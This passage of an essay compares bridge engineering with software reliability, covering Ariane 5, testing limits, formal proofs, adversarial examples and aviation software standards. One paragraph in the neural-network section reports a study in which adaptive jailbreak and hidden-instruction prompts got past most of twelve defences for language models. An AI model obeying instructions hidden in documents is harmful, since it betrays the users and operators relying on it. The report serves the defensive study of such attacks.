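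During the flight, the unnecessary function calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The program converted this number into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The computer reported an error and shut itself down, as its specification required.

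A second, identical unit was running as a backup, but it had failed a fraction of a second before the active unit, for the same reason, so the main computer had nothing to switch to. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary, describes the two failures as simultaneous. The active unit was sending diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow, the boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system fired.

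The programmers had identified seven variables that might become too large, and they protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to use no more than 80 percent of the computer's capacity, and they reasoned that these three had either physical limits or a large margin of safety.

The engineers were right that the horizontal bias would stay within range on Ariane 4. Suppose it never rose above 10,000. The largest number the program could hold was 32,767, which would be a factor of safety of 3.3 in a bridge. If the bias grew in proportion to speed, it would reach 50,000 on Ariane 5 and the factor would fall to 0.66, even though the software had not changed.

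Ariane 5's backup unit was useless because its designers had planned for random hardware failures, not for a software error that would affect both units. If each unit fails on one flight in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one flight in a million. But both units ran the same program and received almost the same measurements, so a number that was too large for one was too large for the other, and the chance of losing both to this error was the same as the chance of losing one. A third or fourth identical unit would have failed too. This is called a common-cause failure. Developers who put several layers of safeguards around an AI system have to ask whether one weakness could defeat them all.

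A separately written backup program might have helped if its programmers had chosen to protect the horizontal bias. But they would have worked from the same specification, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of it. The same omission affected the testing. The Inquiry Board concluded that engineers would have exposed the error if they had mounted the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerations from the planned flight. The engineers had also planned to include real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already proven.

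This supports Holloway's advice to combine analysis with testing, but also shows its limit. A mathematical proof, based on Ariane 4's trajectory, that the number would always fit would have been correct but irrelevant to Ariane 5, as would a thousand tests based on the same trajectory. Leveson (2004), in *The role of software in spacecraft accidents*, warns that software that has run safely in one application can be unsafe in another. The Inquiry Board recommended adding Ariane 5's trajectory to the specifications and tests, and searching the flight software for hidden assumptions about the values it would receive. It also rejected the view, common in the project, that software is correct until it is shown to be faulty.

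Ariane 5 and Tacoma both closely fit the pattern Sibly and Walker describe, in which engineers use a method with a good record under new conditions and forget what its success depended on. The horizontal bias calculation worked only while horizontal speed stayed limited, just as the older suspension bridges had depended on their weight and stiffness. Existing tests could have revealed both problems. Farquharson did test a model of Tacoma in a wind tunnel, but only after the bridge was built.

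The comparison is weaker on theory. No bridge engineer in 1938 could have looked up the critical wind speed for a deck like Tacoma's. Aircraft designers had a theory of wing flutter, but it did not directly apply to a blunt bridge deck. Ariane's programmers, by contrast, knew the largest number a 16-bit integer can hold. They needed the right trajectory and someone responsible for checking it, and more research into programming would not have supplied either.

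The engineers at Tacoma also had four months of visible warning. A bridge close to flutter usually moves more as the wind rises, but a program that can hold values up to 32,767 works correctly at that value and fails at the next. Ariane 4 could therefore fly repeatedly without any sign of trouble. The only warning available was the gap between the largest value recorded in flight and the largest the program could hold, and somebody would have had to recalculate that gap for the new rocket.

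## How a bridge is designed, and where software differs

Most bridges are short, carry ordinary roads and are not mentioned in histories of collapses. In November 1985 Gerard Fox, the designer who blamed failures on extrapolation, explained to Spector and Gifford how engineers produce these ordinary bridges. Fox also had experience with software. According to the National Academies' tribute *Gerard F. Fox*, he had attended IBM's programming schools and written large programs for analysing structures.

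### From first sketch to inspection

A government agency usually orders the bridge and hires an engineering firm to design it. Fox said that agencies chose the firm for its experience, speed and staff, and traditionally ignored its fee because construction costs so much more than design. They chose the builder by competitive bidding.

For a large bridge, two or three engineers sketch ideas together for a few days and narrow them to three or four designs. They score each one for cost, appearance, ease of construction and other factors, and recommend one to the client, who usually holds public hearings. For a small bridge, engineers can usually choose a design from experience or a simple calculation.

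The main design begins with an engineering code. In the United States, the code comes from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials, whose committee generally includes each state's chief bridge engineer. It specifies how much traffic and wind to allow for, how much stress to permit in steel and concrete, and which tests the materials must pass. The committee revised it every year, and Fox admired it as a record of 50 years of collective experience. But it leaves out much of what matters in the largest bridges, so their designers add their own criteria. A new code can also contain mistakes. When Malaysia asked Fox's firm to use a recent British code for the Penang Bridge, the firm "found a lot of bugs in it".

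The engineers then make a mathematical model of the bridge and calculate the forces in it under various combinations of loads. They don't combine full traffic with a full hurricane, because nobody would be driving during the hurricane. They want a high factor of safety against everyday traffic and accept a low one against a major earthquake. Once they know the forces, they choose the size of each part and design the connections. Fox thought designing the connections was probably the most important step, because so much goes wrong there.

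The usual factor of safety was 1.8, and Fox said the models came within 10 to 20 percent of the actual structures. With that factor, a beam expected to carry 500 tonnes is built to carry 900. If the traffic is a fifth heavier than expected, and the force on the beam is a further fifth higher than the model predicts, the beam carries 720 tonnes. The true factor is then 1.25, and the bridge stands. The engineers didn't have to know in advance which of their figures was wrong.

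An engineer who did not work on the design checks the calculations and then the drawings, and both the designer and the checker sign each calculation sheet. If a computer did the calculation, the checker confirms that the inputs were right and the outputs sensible, but does not check the program itself. Fox thought the checking could be more rigorous. He said checkers tend to follow what the designer did and overlook things the designer should have included but didn't.

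The builder turns each drawing into two to five more detailed ones that show every bolt hole, and the design firm reviews those too. After the bridge opens, inspectors should look at it every year and examine it closely about every five. Inspection is especially important for long bridges without redundancy, such as those held up by two trusses, where the failure of one member may bring down the bridge. Fox said that designers often left out redundancy because of its cost and tried to compensate with a higher factor of safety. An ordinary motorway overpass rests on many parallel beams and would probably survive the loss of one.

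| Fox's figures | Small bridge | Large bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Design effort | 1–5 person-years | 10–30 person-years, up to 150 for the very largest |
| Main design phase | 3–6 months at most | 2–3 years |
| Drawings | 10 or more | 50–200 |
| Construction | 6–8 months | 3–4 years |

Design accounted for less than 6 percent of the total cost. At most a third of that, or about 2 percent of the total, was spent working out what to build, and the rest went to drawing plans and writing specifications. The results were good, but Fox estimated that perhaps 100 old small bridges failed each year, usually without killing anyone. The main causes were increased loads and corroded or cracked metal.

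### The differences Spector and Gifford found

Spector and Gifford recognised much of this from computing. Programmers also divide a design into parts, give them to separate teams and worry about how the parts will fit together. But the two editors also noticed several differences:

| | Bridges | Computer systems in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Similar steps and staffing each time | Much less structured |
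| Requirements and materials | National standards | Few standards, though more seemed likely |
| Checking | Formal at every stage, then inspection on site | Less formal in many software groups |
| Tools for analysis | As good as those of computer hardware designers | Less advanced for software |
| Plans | Complete before construction | Rarely complete so far in advance |
| Size of the design | Fewer person-years | More person-years |
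| Failure modes | Far fewer | Far more |

Programmers could remove several of these differences by copying bridge designers' habits, and the more careful ones did. *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) describes companies where senior designers reviewed every specification and programmers had to defend their decisions to colleagues before a project could move on. The difference in the number of failure modes is harder to remove, because it depends partly on the nature of programs.

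### Why a program has no factor of safety

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft, resigned in June 1985 from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He thought nobody could ever trust its software. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that traditional engineering deals mainly with continuous systems, in which a small change in the input causes a correspondingly small change in the output.

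Suppose a steel beam sags 20 millimetres under 10 tonnes and 40 millimetres under 20. If engineers know that each extra tonne adds at most 3 millimetres, they can calculate without another test that the beam will sag between 25 and 35 millimetres under 15 tonnes. But if a payroll program works on 28 February and 1 March, programmers can't conclude that it will work on 29 February, because whoever wrote it may have forgotten about leap years.

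Parnas wrote that before computers, most systems that jumped from one state to another had few enough states for engineers to test them all. Computer circuits have a huge number of states, but they consist largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test completely. Programs seldom have this repetitive structure. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

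A slender column can stay almost straight as the load on it grows and then suddenly bow, so Parnas went too far when he wrote that a continuous system "can contain no hidden surprises". Engineers can fill in the gaps between tests only if they also know how fast the output can change, like the 3 millimetres per tonne in the example. Parnas partly allowed for this by assuming that engineers kept every component within its normal operating range. Some programs also respond smoothly, such as one that averages temperatures and gives almost the same answer if one reading changes slightly. But programmers can rarely put a limit on how fast the output of a whole program can change.

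The factor of safety depends on the same kind of knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained that over-engineering requires continuity and an identifiable source of stress, and that software normally lacks both. A beam that holds 900 tonnes will hold 500, because 500 tonnes is a milder version of the same load. A payroll program can't be tested this way, because no date is a more severe version of 29 February. Programmers can leave a margin for one particular number, as Ariane 4's did, or test a server with more users than it will ever have. Overload tests can expose bugs, but passing them doesn't show that the program will give the right answer to an input nobody tried.

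Hoare counted defensive programming as a form of over-engineering. A defensive program checks its own data as it runs and might, for example, reject a date of birth in the future. These checks can catch mistakes that nobody predicted, much as a factor of safety protects a bridge from them. But a programmer can't calculate how large a mistake the checks will absorb.

### The limits of testing

Without a safety margin, a software maker could try to show that a program is reliable by running it for long enough. For critical systems on airliners, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini reported, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement formally excluded software faults, an exemption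 they considered unreasonable.

If a program fails at random at a steady rate of λ failures an hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To show with 99 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, testers need a run so long that a program with exactly that failure rate would get through it only 1 percent of the time:

e^(−t/1,000,000,000) = 0.01

t = 1,000,000,000 × ln 100 ≈ 4.6 billion hours

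That is about 525,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would take 525 years, and after a single failure the testers would have to fix the program and start again. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the general rule as 4.6 × 10ˣ hours for a failure rate below 10⁻ˣ, or 3 × 10ˣ hours if 95 percent confidence is enough.

Testing is more practical for programs that seldom receive an input. For a target about ten times stricter, Butler and Finelli calculate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing would take over a million years for a program that receives ten inputs a second, as a flight control system might. A program that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years, if testers could feed it ten a second. But programs that receive inputs less often usually do more work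 on each one, so few would gain this much.

The calculation also assumes that the tests match future use exactly and that the testers notice every failure. Ladkin describes a program whose developer had designed it not to rely on GPS and assured the assessors that it didn't. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. No amount of testing with a good GPS signal would have revealed that weakness.

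Engineers trust a new bridge without testing it for a billion hours because they have a theory of how it carries its load, a margin in case the theory is slightly wrong, and experience with similar bridges. Programmers have less of this evidence, which is the main reason the testing calculation is so discouraging for software. A good track record doesn't replace that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if we know only that a method has succeeded in all n previous uses, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, the method still has a 10 percent chance of failing on the ninth product.

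### Design, change and attack

Copying a program costs almost nothing, so software has no construction stage comparable to pouring a bridge's concrete. The program text is the whole design, and another program, the compiler, translates it into instructions for the machine. The people who build a bridge also read its design and send questions back to the designer, whereas a compiler detects only certain kinds of mistake.

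Butler and Finelli point out that software doesn't rust or crack, so its faults are there from the beginning. This is a difference from bridges, but it isn't unique to software. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a machine with the same functions and complexity would be just as hard to validate if engineers built it entirely from hardware. Software makes complexity easier to add, so people ask for more of it.

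Owners also keep changing their software. Hoare mentions telephone exchanges that ran on tens of millions of lines of code and received thousands of updates a year. Bridges change too, but more slowly. During the Penang project, the builder proposed steel bars in place of wire cables to save money. This altered the stiffness of the bridge, and Fox's firm had to analyse parts of it again. Engineers could calculate how the bars would affect the rest of the bridge because the effect travelled through forces. A change to one part of a program can affect a distant part because both use the same data. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make a safety-critical program worse by any amount, so its earlier failure-free hours become weak evidence that it is reliable.

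Yet programs also improve when programmers change them in use. Parnas reported that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that debugging notes covered the walls of trucks carrying computers in Vietnam. He thought software became reliable only through such repairs, and programmers would have had no chance to make them during a missile shield's one short war.

The shield would also have faced an enemy who could choose new missiles and decoys to defeat it. More ordinary software has attackers too. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A typical user will never meet such a fault, but an attacker who discovers the input that triggers it can use it right away on every copy. People also attack bridges with explosives, but one attack doesn't bring down every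 bridge of the same design. A factor of safety also requires an expected load, and a program's designer can't state one for an attacker who is looking for whatever the designer overlooked.

### Why software works as well as it does

These arguments suggest that large programs should hardly work at all. In 1996 Hoare, who helped found the study of mathematical proofs about programs, asked why they did. By rough estimates, professional programs contained between one and ten errors per thousand lines, so a system of ten million lines would have 10,000 to 100,000 of them. In the 1970s it had seemed reasonable to predict that unreliability would stop programs from growing, but they kept growing, with very little use of proof. Software errors accounted for only about ten of the several thousand deaths that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie attributed to dependence on computers, and most of those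 ten were from radiation overdoses. Cook (2018), in *Software quality*, observed that Hoare's question was still open some twenty years later, when systems were far larger.

Hoare credited the same methods that other engineers use. Besides reviews, he emphasised testing, which he regarded as a check on the people and methods that produced a program. If a test fails, a good organisation looks for the flaw in its way of working as well as the error in the program. He was surprised that plain debugging, which corrects each error as it turns up, also worked. He compared it to swatting mosquitoes one at a time, which is useless against real mosquitoes but would work if some bit immediately and the rest hardly ever did. Programmers could likewise fix the errors that soon cause trouble and live with those that rarely do.

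Littlewood and Strigini's figures fit this explanation. In one military control system, the expected running time before the next failure rose by a factor of 3.6, from 289 units to 1,054, as testers removed faults. To achieve this, they had to increase the total testing time almost twelvefold, because they had found the common faults early and the remaining ones took longer and longer to find.

Hoare and Parnas can therefore both be right. Regehr, a computer scientist who has written about Hoare's paper, notes that testers cover only an infinitesimal fraction of the paths through a program. But users follow the same few paths again and again, and testing and repair have cleared those of errors. This explains why telephones and office programs are dependable. It is much less reassuring for a system that must not fail in a billion hours, or one that attackers can steer onto other paths. The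 low number of deaths is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many dangerous machines still had hardware safeguards, as the Therac-20 did. That number also depends on whether a program that correctly follows mistaken requirements is counted as having an error.

### People who have done both jobs

The consultant Hillel Wayne tried to settle the comparison with *The Crossover Project*, for which in 2019 and 2020 he interviewed seventeen traditional engineers who had become software developers. In *Are We Really Engineers?*, Wayne (2024) concludes that software developers are engineers, that their field isn't very different from other engineering fields, and that software developers and traditional engineers have much to teach each other.

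Such people are less likely to idealise bridge building than programmers who have never done any. But there were only seventeen of them, all had chosen to move into software, and someone who found the two kinds of work completely different might not have stayed. They are also better placed to judge how people plan, check and compromise than how often a program will fail. In *Software Engineering—Missing in Action*, Parnas concluded more harshly that researchers and practitioners had failed to create a new engineering discipline. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because individual developers can work like engineers even if their field has no agreed body of knowledge that all of them must learn.

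The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra rejected all such comparisons. In his 1988 essay *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science*, he called the computer a radical novelty, something people can't understand by extending what they already know. One reason was the range of scales in computing, since a computation can last about a billion times as long as its smallest step. Another was the discontinuity that Parnas had described, in which changing a single bit can have drastic effects. Dijkstra also disliked the phrase "software maintenance", because programs don't wear out. He wanted students to treat programs as formulas and prove them correct, and proposed an introductory course in which they could not run their programs.

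Dijkstra gave good reasons not to borrow the factor of safety. They aren't reasons to reject independent checkers, accident inquiries or inspections, which exist because people make mistakes and fail to notice their own. Dijkstra's remedy also came from an older subject, mathematics.

### Proof as a theory of software

Proof is the best answer to the claim that programmers have no theory. Consider a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. After k steps its running total should be k(k + 1)/2. This is true at the start, when both k and the total are 0. The next step adds k + 1, which makes the total (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, as the formula gives for k + 1. The program is therefore correct for every n, including values nobody has tried. Logic justifies this conclusion about a discrete system, much as continuity lets an engineer predict how a beam will behave under untested loads.

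The proof is sound, but it assumes that the computer can store any whole number. If the computer stores the total in 16 bits, as Ariane 5's software stored the horizontal bias, the program works up to n = 255 and fails at 256.

In 1985 Parnas had never seen a proof of a program as long as 500 lines. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said there were no such problems yet. Two later systems went much further. One is CompCert, a compiler for the language C developed by the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues. It has a mathematical proof that the machine instructions it produces do what the original program specifies. In 2011 Regehr and three colleagues reported that they had found more than 325 previously unknown bugs by testing C compilers with randomly generated programs.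 In CompCert they found a few mistakes in parts that the proof did not cover, but after about six years of computer time they had found no case in which the proven part produced wrong instructions.

The other system is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs can do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues in Australia announced a proof that its 8,700 lines of C met their specification. Earlier testing and use had exposed 16 defects, and the proof exposed another 144. The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with about two for the kernel itself. That much work is normal for designing a large bridge, which Fox put at 10 to 30 person-years, but it is a great deal for 8,700 lines of code.

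Software does have a theory in the strict sense, as both systems show, though most programmers work without using it. The theory also has limits. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler worked correctly, and it did not cover attacks that work out secrets from how long an operation takes. Nobody can prove that a specification describes what people need, a deeper difficulty that Parnas raised in 1985 and that also lay behind Leveson's worry about mistaken requirements.

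### Whether neural networks regain a margin

This difficulty is severe for neural networks, the machine-learning programs that recognise images or produce text. Nobody can write an exact specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so people train a network on examples instead. But Parnas's main objection does not seem to apply to networks. An image classifier multiplies the brightness values in a picture by numbers called weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. The scores it produces change continuously with the picture, so making a pixel slightly darker changes them only slightly.

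In 2013 Christian Szegedy and his colleagues found that this did not make classifiers safe. They could change a picture so slightly that a person saw no difference, yet the network would give the wrong answer with high confidence. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. The following year, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues explained that tiny changes across an input can add up, an effect that appears even in a classifier with a single layer.

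A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values. Let each run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01, and let the classifier favour the right answer by a score of 3. If random noise moves every value up or down by one step, most of the effects cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.015. If an attacker chooses the direction of each step to match its weight, nothing cancels and the score shifts by 5.9:

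| Change of one step in every value | Typical shift in the score | Factor of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.015 | About 200 |
| Chosen by an attacker | 5.9 | About 0.5 |

The classifier can tolerate a great deal of random noise, but it has no safety margin against an attacker, even when each individual change is the same size. Testing it with random noise would therefore make it seem much safer than it is. The classifier is continuous, but its output can change far too quickly when the input shifts in a few particular directions, which rarely happens in ordinary use.

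Researchers have recovered part of the margin. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) had a network classify many noisy copies of a picture and took the most common answer. They measured the size of a change to the picture as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all its values. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and a fraction p of the copies receive the most common answer, no change smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the limit is about 1.16. This is a margin in the bridge designer's sense because it covers changes nobody has tried. But a change of that size, spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, shifts each by less than one brightness step. The method guaranteed correct answers for 49 percent of a standard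 set of photographs against changes of up to 0.5.

Another approach is to train the network on adversarial examples. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74 percent accuracy on small pictures when attackers could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Networks classify nearly all of the same pictures correctly when nobody alters them. The researchers predicted that larger networks and more data would raise the figure only to about 90 percent, and estimated that people would do no better, because some of the altered pictures no longer show what their labels say. The guarantee or the score applies only to the kind of change the researchers measured. Turning a picture slightly can change nearly every pixel value by more than 8 steps and still leave the picture easy to recognise.

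Language models reintroduce the jumps Parnas described, because their input is text and nothing lies halfway between two words. Engineers can't test a model with a slightly stronger sentence the way they test a beam with a slightly heavier load. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve defences against prompts that make a model break its rules or obey instructions hidden in a document. Most of the defences had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the twelve more than 90 percent of the time.

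## Safety standards for software in aircraft and industry

Standards for safety-critical software mostly tell developers what work to do and what records to keep, because a program has no physical part to measure in the way a boiler inspector can check a plate's thickness against an engineering code. The main standard in civil aviation is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued in January 2012, updating versions from 1982, 1985 and 1992. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it as one way to get software approved. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, applicants who use DO-178C should satisfy every objective for their software's level.

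### From hazard to software level

The work starts with the whole aircraft. Engineers list what each system does and ask what would follow if it stopped, did the wrong thing or acted when nobody wanted it to. They put each failure into one of five classes. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains that the worse the class, the rarer the failure has to be, and that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. The class also determines the level of the software involved. Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, gives the number of objectives at each level:

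| Failure class | Typical effect | Target rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | Below 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Below 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, physical distress | Below 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slight loss of capability or comfort | – | D | 26 |
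| No effect | None | – | E | None |

The figure of one in a billion comes from a simple calculation. Suppose that 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total, and that each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic kinds of failure apiece. If each of those 100 kinds of failure happens once in a billion flight hours, the fleet will have about one catastrophe in its lifetime, on average. Rushby notes that manufacturers now build some types in the thousands and airlines fly them more intensively, but regulators have kept the figure. On the same assumptions, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft would have about 50 catastrophes on average if each kind of failure happened at the target rate.

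### Tracing and independent review

Developers turn a system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and finally into source code and executable code. For example, "keep the fuel balanced" might become "open the valve between the tanks if they differ by more than 500 kilograms", and then a rule for how often to read the gauges and which reading to trust. *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) describes these steps and the checks on each.

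Developers also have to record which requirement each piece of code serves and which test checks it. By following these links, a reviewer may find requirements that nobody implemented, or code that no requirement called for and that could do something unexpected in flight. At Level D, the links do not have to extend to the code (*A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331*, 2020).

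For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it. This applies to 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A but only 2 of the 26 at Level D. The requirement is similar to having a second engineer sign a bridge designer's calculations.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States can't review everything itself, so it leaves much of the oversight to engineers whom it approves but manufacturers employ. Rushby acknowledges that this looks like a conflict of interest, but he reports the argument that insiders know the system better and that more people can do the checking. Steamboat owners also paid their own inspectors in 1838, but those inspectors had no equivalent of the long list of things that aviation engineers must look for.

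### The strictest coverage test

Developers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that this order matters because someone who writes tests by reading the code will never notice a requirement that the programmer forgot.

At Level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At Level B, they must also make every decision in the program come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

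Consider the spoilers on an airliner's wings, panels that rise after landing to help the aircraft stop. Suppose that the program raises them when

(A and B) or C

is true, where A means that the left landing gear is carrying weight, B means that the right landing gear is, and C means that the wheels are spinning fast. There are eight combinations of true (T) and false (F), but four are enough:

| Test (A, B, C) | Do the spoilers rise? | What the test shows |
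|---|---|---|
| TTF | Yes | Starting point |
| FTF | No | Changing only A from TTF changes the outcome |
| TFF | No | Changing only B from TTF changes the outcome |
| TFT | Yes | Changing only C from TFF changes the outcome |

At Level B, the tests TTF and FTF would be enough, because the first gives yes and the second gives no. A faulty program that checked only the left landing gear would pass both. It would fail TFF, where the left gear carries weight but the spoilers should stay down.

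At Level A, a decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination of conditions would take 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of the logical expressions in five airborne systems. About four fifths of the expressions had a single condition, but two expressions had 36 or more. For 36 conditions, 37 tests may be enough, whereas testing all 69 billion combinations at 100 tests a second would take about 22 years.

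With fewer tests, some mistakes can go undetected. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "A and (B or C)". This expression gives the same answers as the correct one on all four tests, and the tests fully cover it too. A fifth test, FTT, would expose the mistake, because the spoilers should rise but the faulty program would keep them down.

### The industrial standard IEC 61508

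Outside aviation, the most general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers electrical and programmable safety systems, such as those that shut a valve when a chemical tank overheats. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with one range of failure rates for systems that have to act no more than once a year and another for systems that act more often or run continuously.

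| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

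Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the tank's owner will accept a burst no more than once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail no more than once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 3.

Engineers can estimate how often the sensor and the valve will fail from records of similar parts. They have no such records for a new program, so the software part of the standard lists techniques and recommends more demanding ones at higher levels. A SIL 3 label on a program therefore means that its developers used methods the standard considers suitable for SIL 3, not that anyone has measured a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or better.

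The current edition is the second, and IEC (2010) published its software part on 30 April 2010. The final draft of the third edition's software part was registered on 1 June 2026 and is listed for circulation on 24 August, according to *IEC 61508-3 ED3* from Albania's standards directorate, DPS. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, the revision clarifies the requirements on formal methods and extends those for reaching the two highest levels.

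### The accident record

The best evidence for the aviation standard is how few aircraft have crashed because of software. In 2011 Rushby wrote that nobody had ascribed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Dewi Daniels, who helped to write DO-178C, repeated the claim for aircraft destroyed in passenger service in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), when airlines flew more than 22,000 jets. He called this "a comforting and surprising result".

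The claim depends on a narrow meaning of software error. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw. Its right landing gear touched down about nine seconds before the left, and water on the runway kept the wheels from spinning up. The A320's rule for raising the spoilers was similar to the one in the example above, and the aircraft was in the state FTF. The spoilers stayed down, which would have been the correct result in a Level A test. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, killing two people.

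Daniels lists incidents in which the software followed requirements that turned out to be unsafe, and cites Warsaw as typical. Rushby likewise found that essentially all failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. This is good evidence that developers of airborne software implement requirements correctly, but much weaker evidence about whether the requirements themselves are right.

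Pilots also deserve some of the credit. When faulty readings upset a Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that crews are becoming less able to cope when automation fails. If so, the same software would cause more accidents.

In a more recent incident, on 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down in cruise, slightly injuring 22 people. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, reports that Airbus traced the problem to a change to approved flight-control software. The new release was vulnerable when a particle of radiation flipped a bit in the computer. Designers are familiar with this hazard and usually have several computers do the same calculation and take the majority answer. Some also store three copies of important values.

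*Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reports that Airbus told airlines to go back to the earlier version, a change that affected a large portion of the A320 fleet. Daniels suspects that the new release contained a function that the other computers did not cross-check, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was still investigating when he published this guess in May 2026.

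### Why following a process does not give a failure rate

The hazard classes have target failure rates, but the software objectives are about correctness. Rushby calls this a conundrum. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, plus stricter test coverage and more independent checking, yet its target failure rate is a hundred times lower. Nobody has shown that the extra work makes failures a hundred times rarer, and showing it by testing would take hundreds of thousands of years.

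The little evidence available is not encouraging. Daniels cites Andy German's analysis of military transport software, which found no significant difference in anomalies per line between Levels A and B. Umer compared two Level A projects aiming for the same objectives, and the one that used short development cycles had less than half the defect density of the other. Two projects at one company are weak evidence, and defects found during development may never matter in flight. Still, the result suggests that software can meet the objectives and vary widely in quality.

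Rushby offers a reply based on work by the software reliability researcher Bev Littlewood and others. A program is perfect, in their sense, if it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Reviews and proofs can't measure a failure rate, but they can reasonably make someone more confident that a program is perfect. The chance of a failure is then no more than

chance that the program is imperfect × chance that an imperfect program fails

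If there is one chance in 10,000 that a program is imperfect, and an imperfect one would fail on one occasion in 1,000, the chance of failure on any given occasion is one in 10 million. Nuclear regulators assume that the program is imperfect and rely on testing to limit how often it would fail. Aviation regulators in effect assume that an imperfect program would fail every time, and rely on the development process to make the chance of imperfection tiny.

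This explains how process evidence could support a failure rate, but somebody still has to choose the numbers. Based on the incidents on record, Rushby thought recent airborne software might fail about once in 10 million hours or more often, which is at least a hundred times the target rate for Level A.

Defenders of the standard also point out that investigators study every accident, designs change slowly, and a few experienced companies do most of the work. Rushby thinks these features of the industry may explain much of its good safety record, and he worries that outsourcing is eroding them. Daniels argues against cutting the standard's objectives to save money, since nobody knows which ones matter. He proposed having one team verify an existing program to Level D while a second verified it to Level C, then B, then A, recording the defects found and the effort spent at each level. This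 would show what each level adds, which can't be determined from the accident record.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Daniels (2020) notes in *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* that both aircraft were less than four months old.

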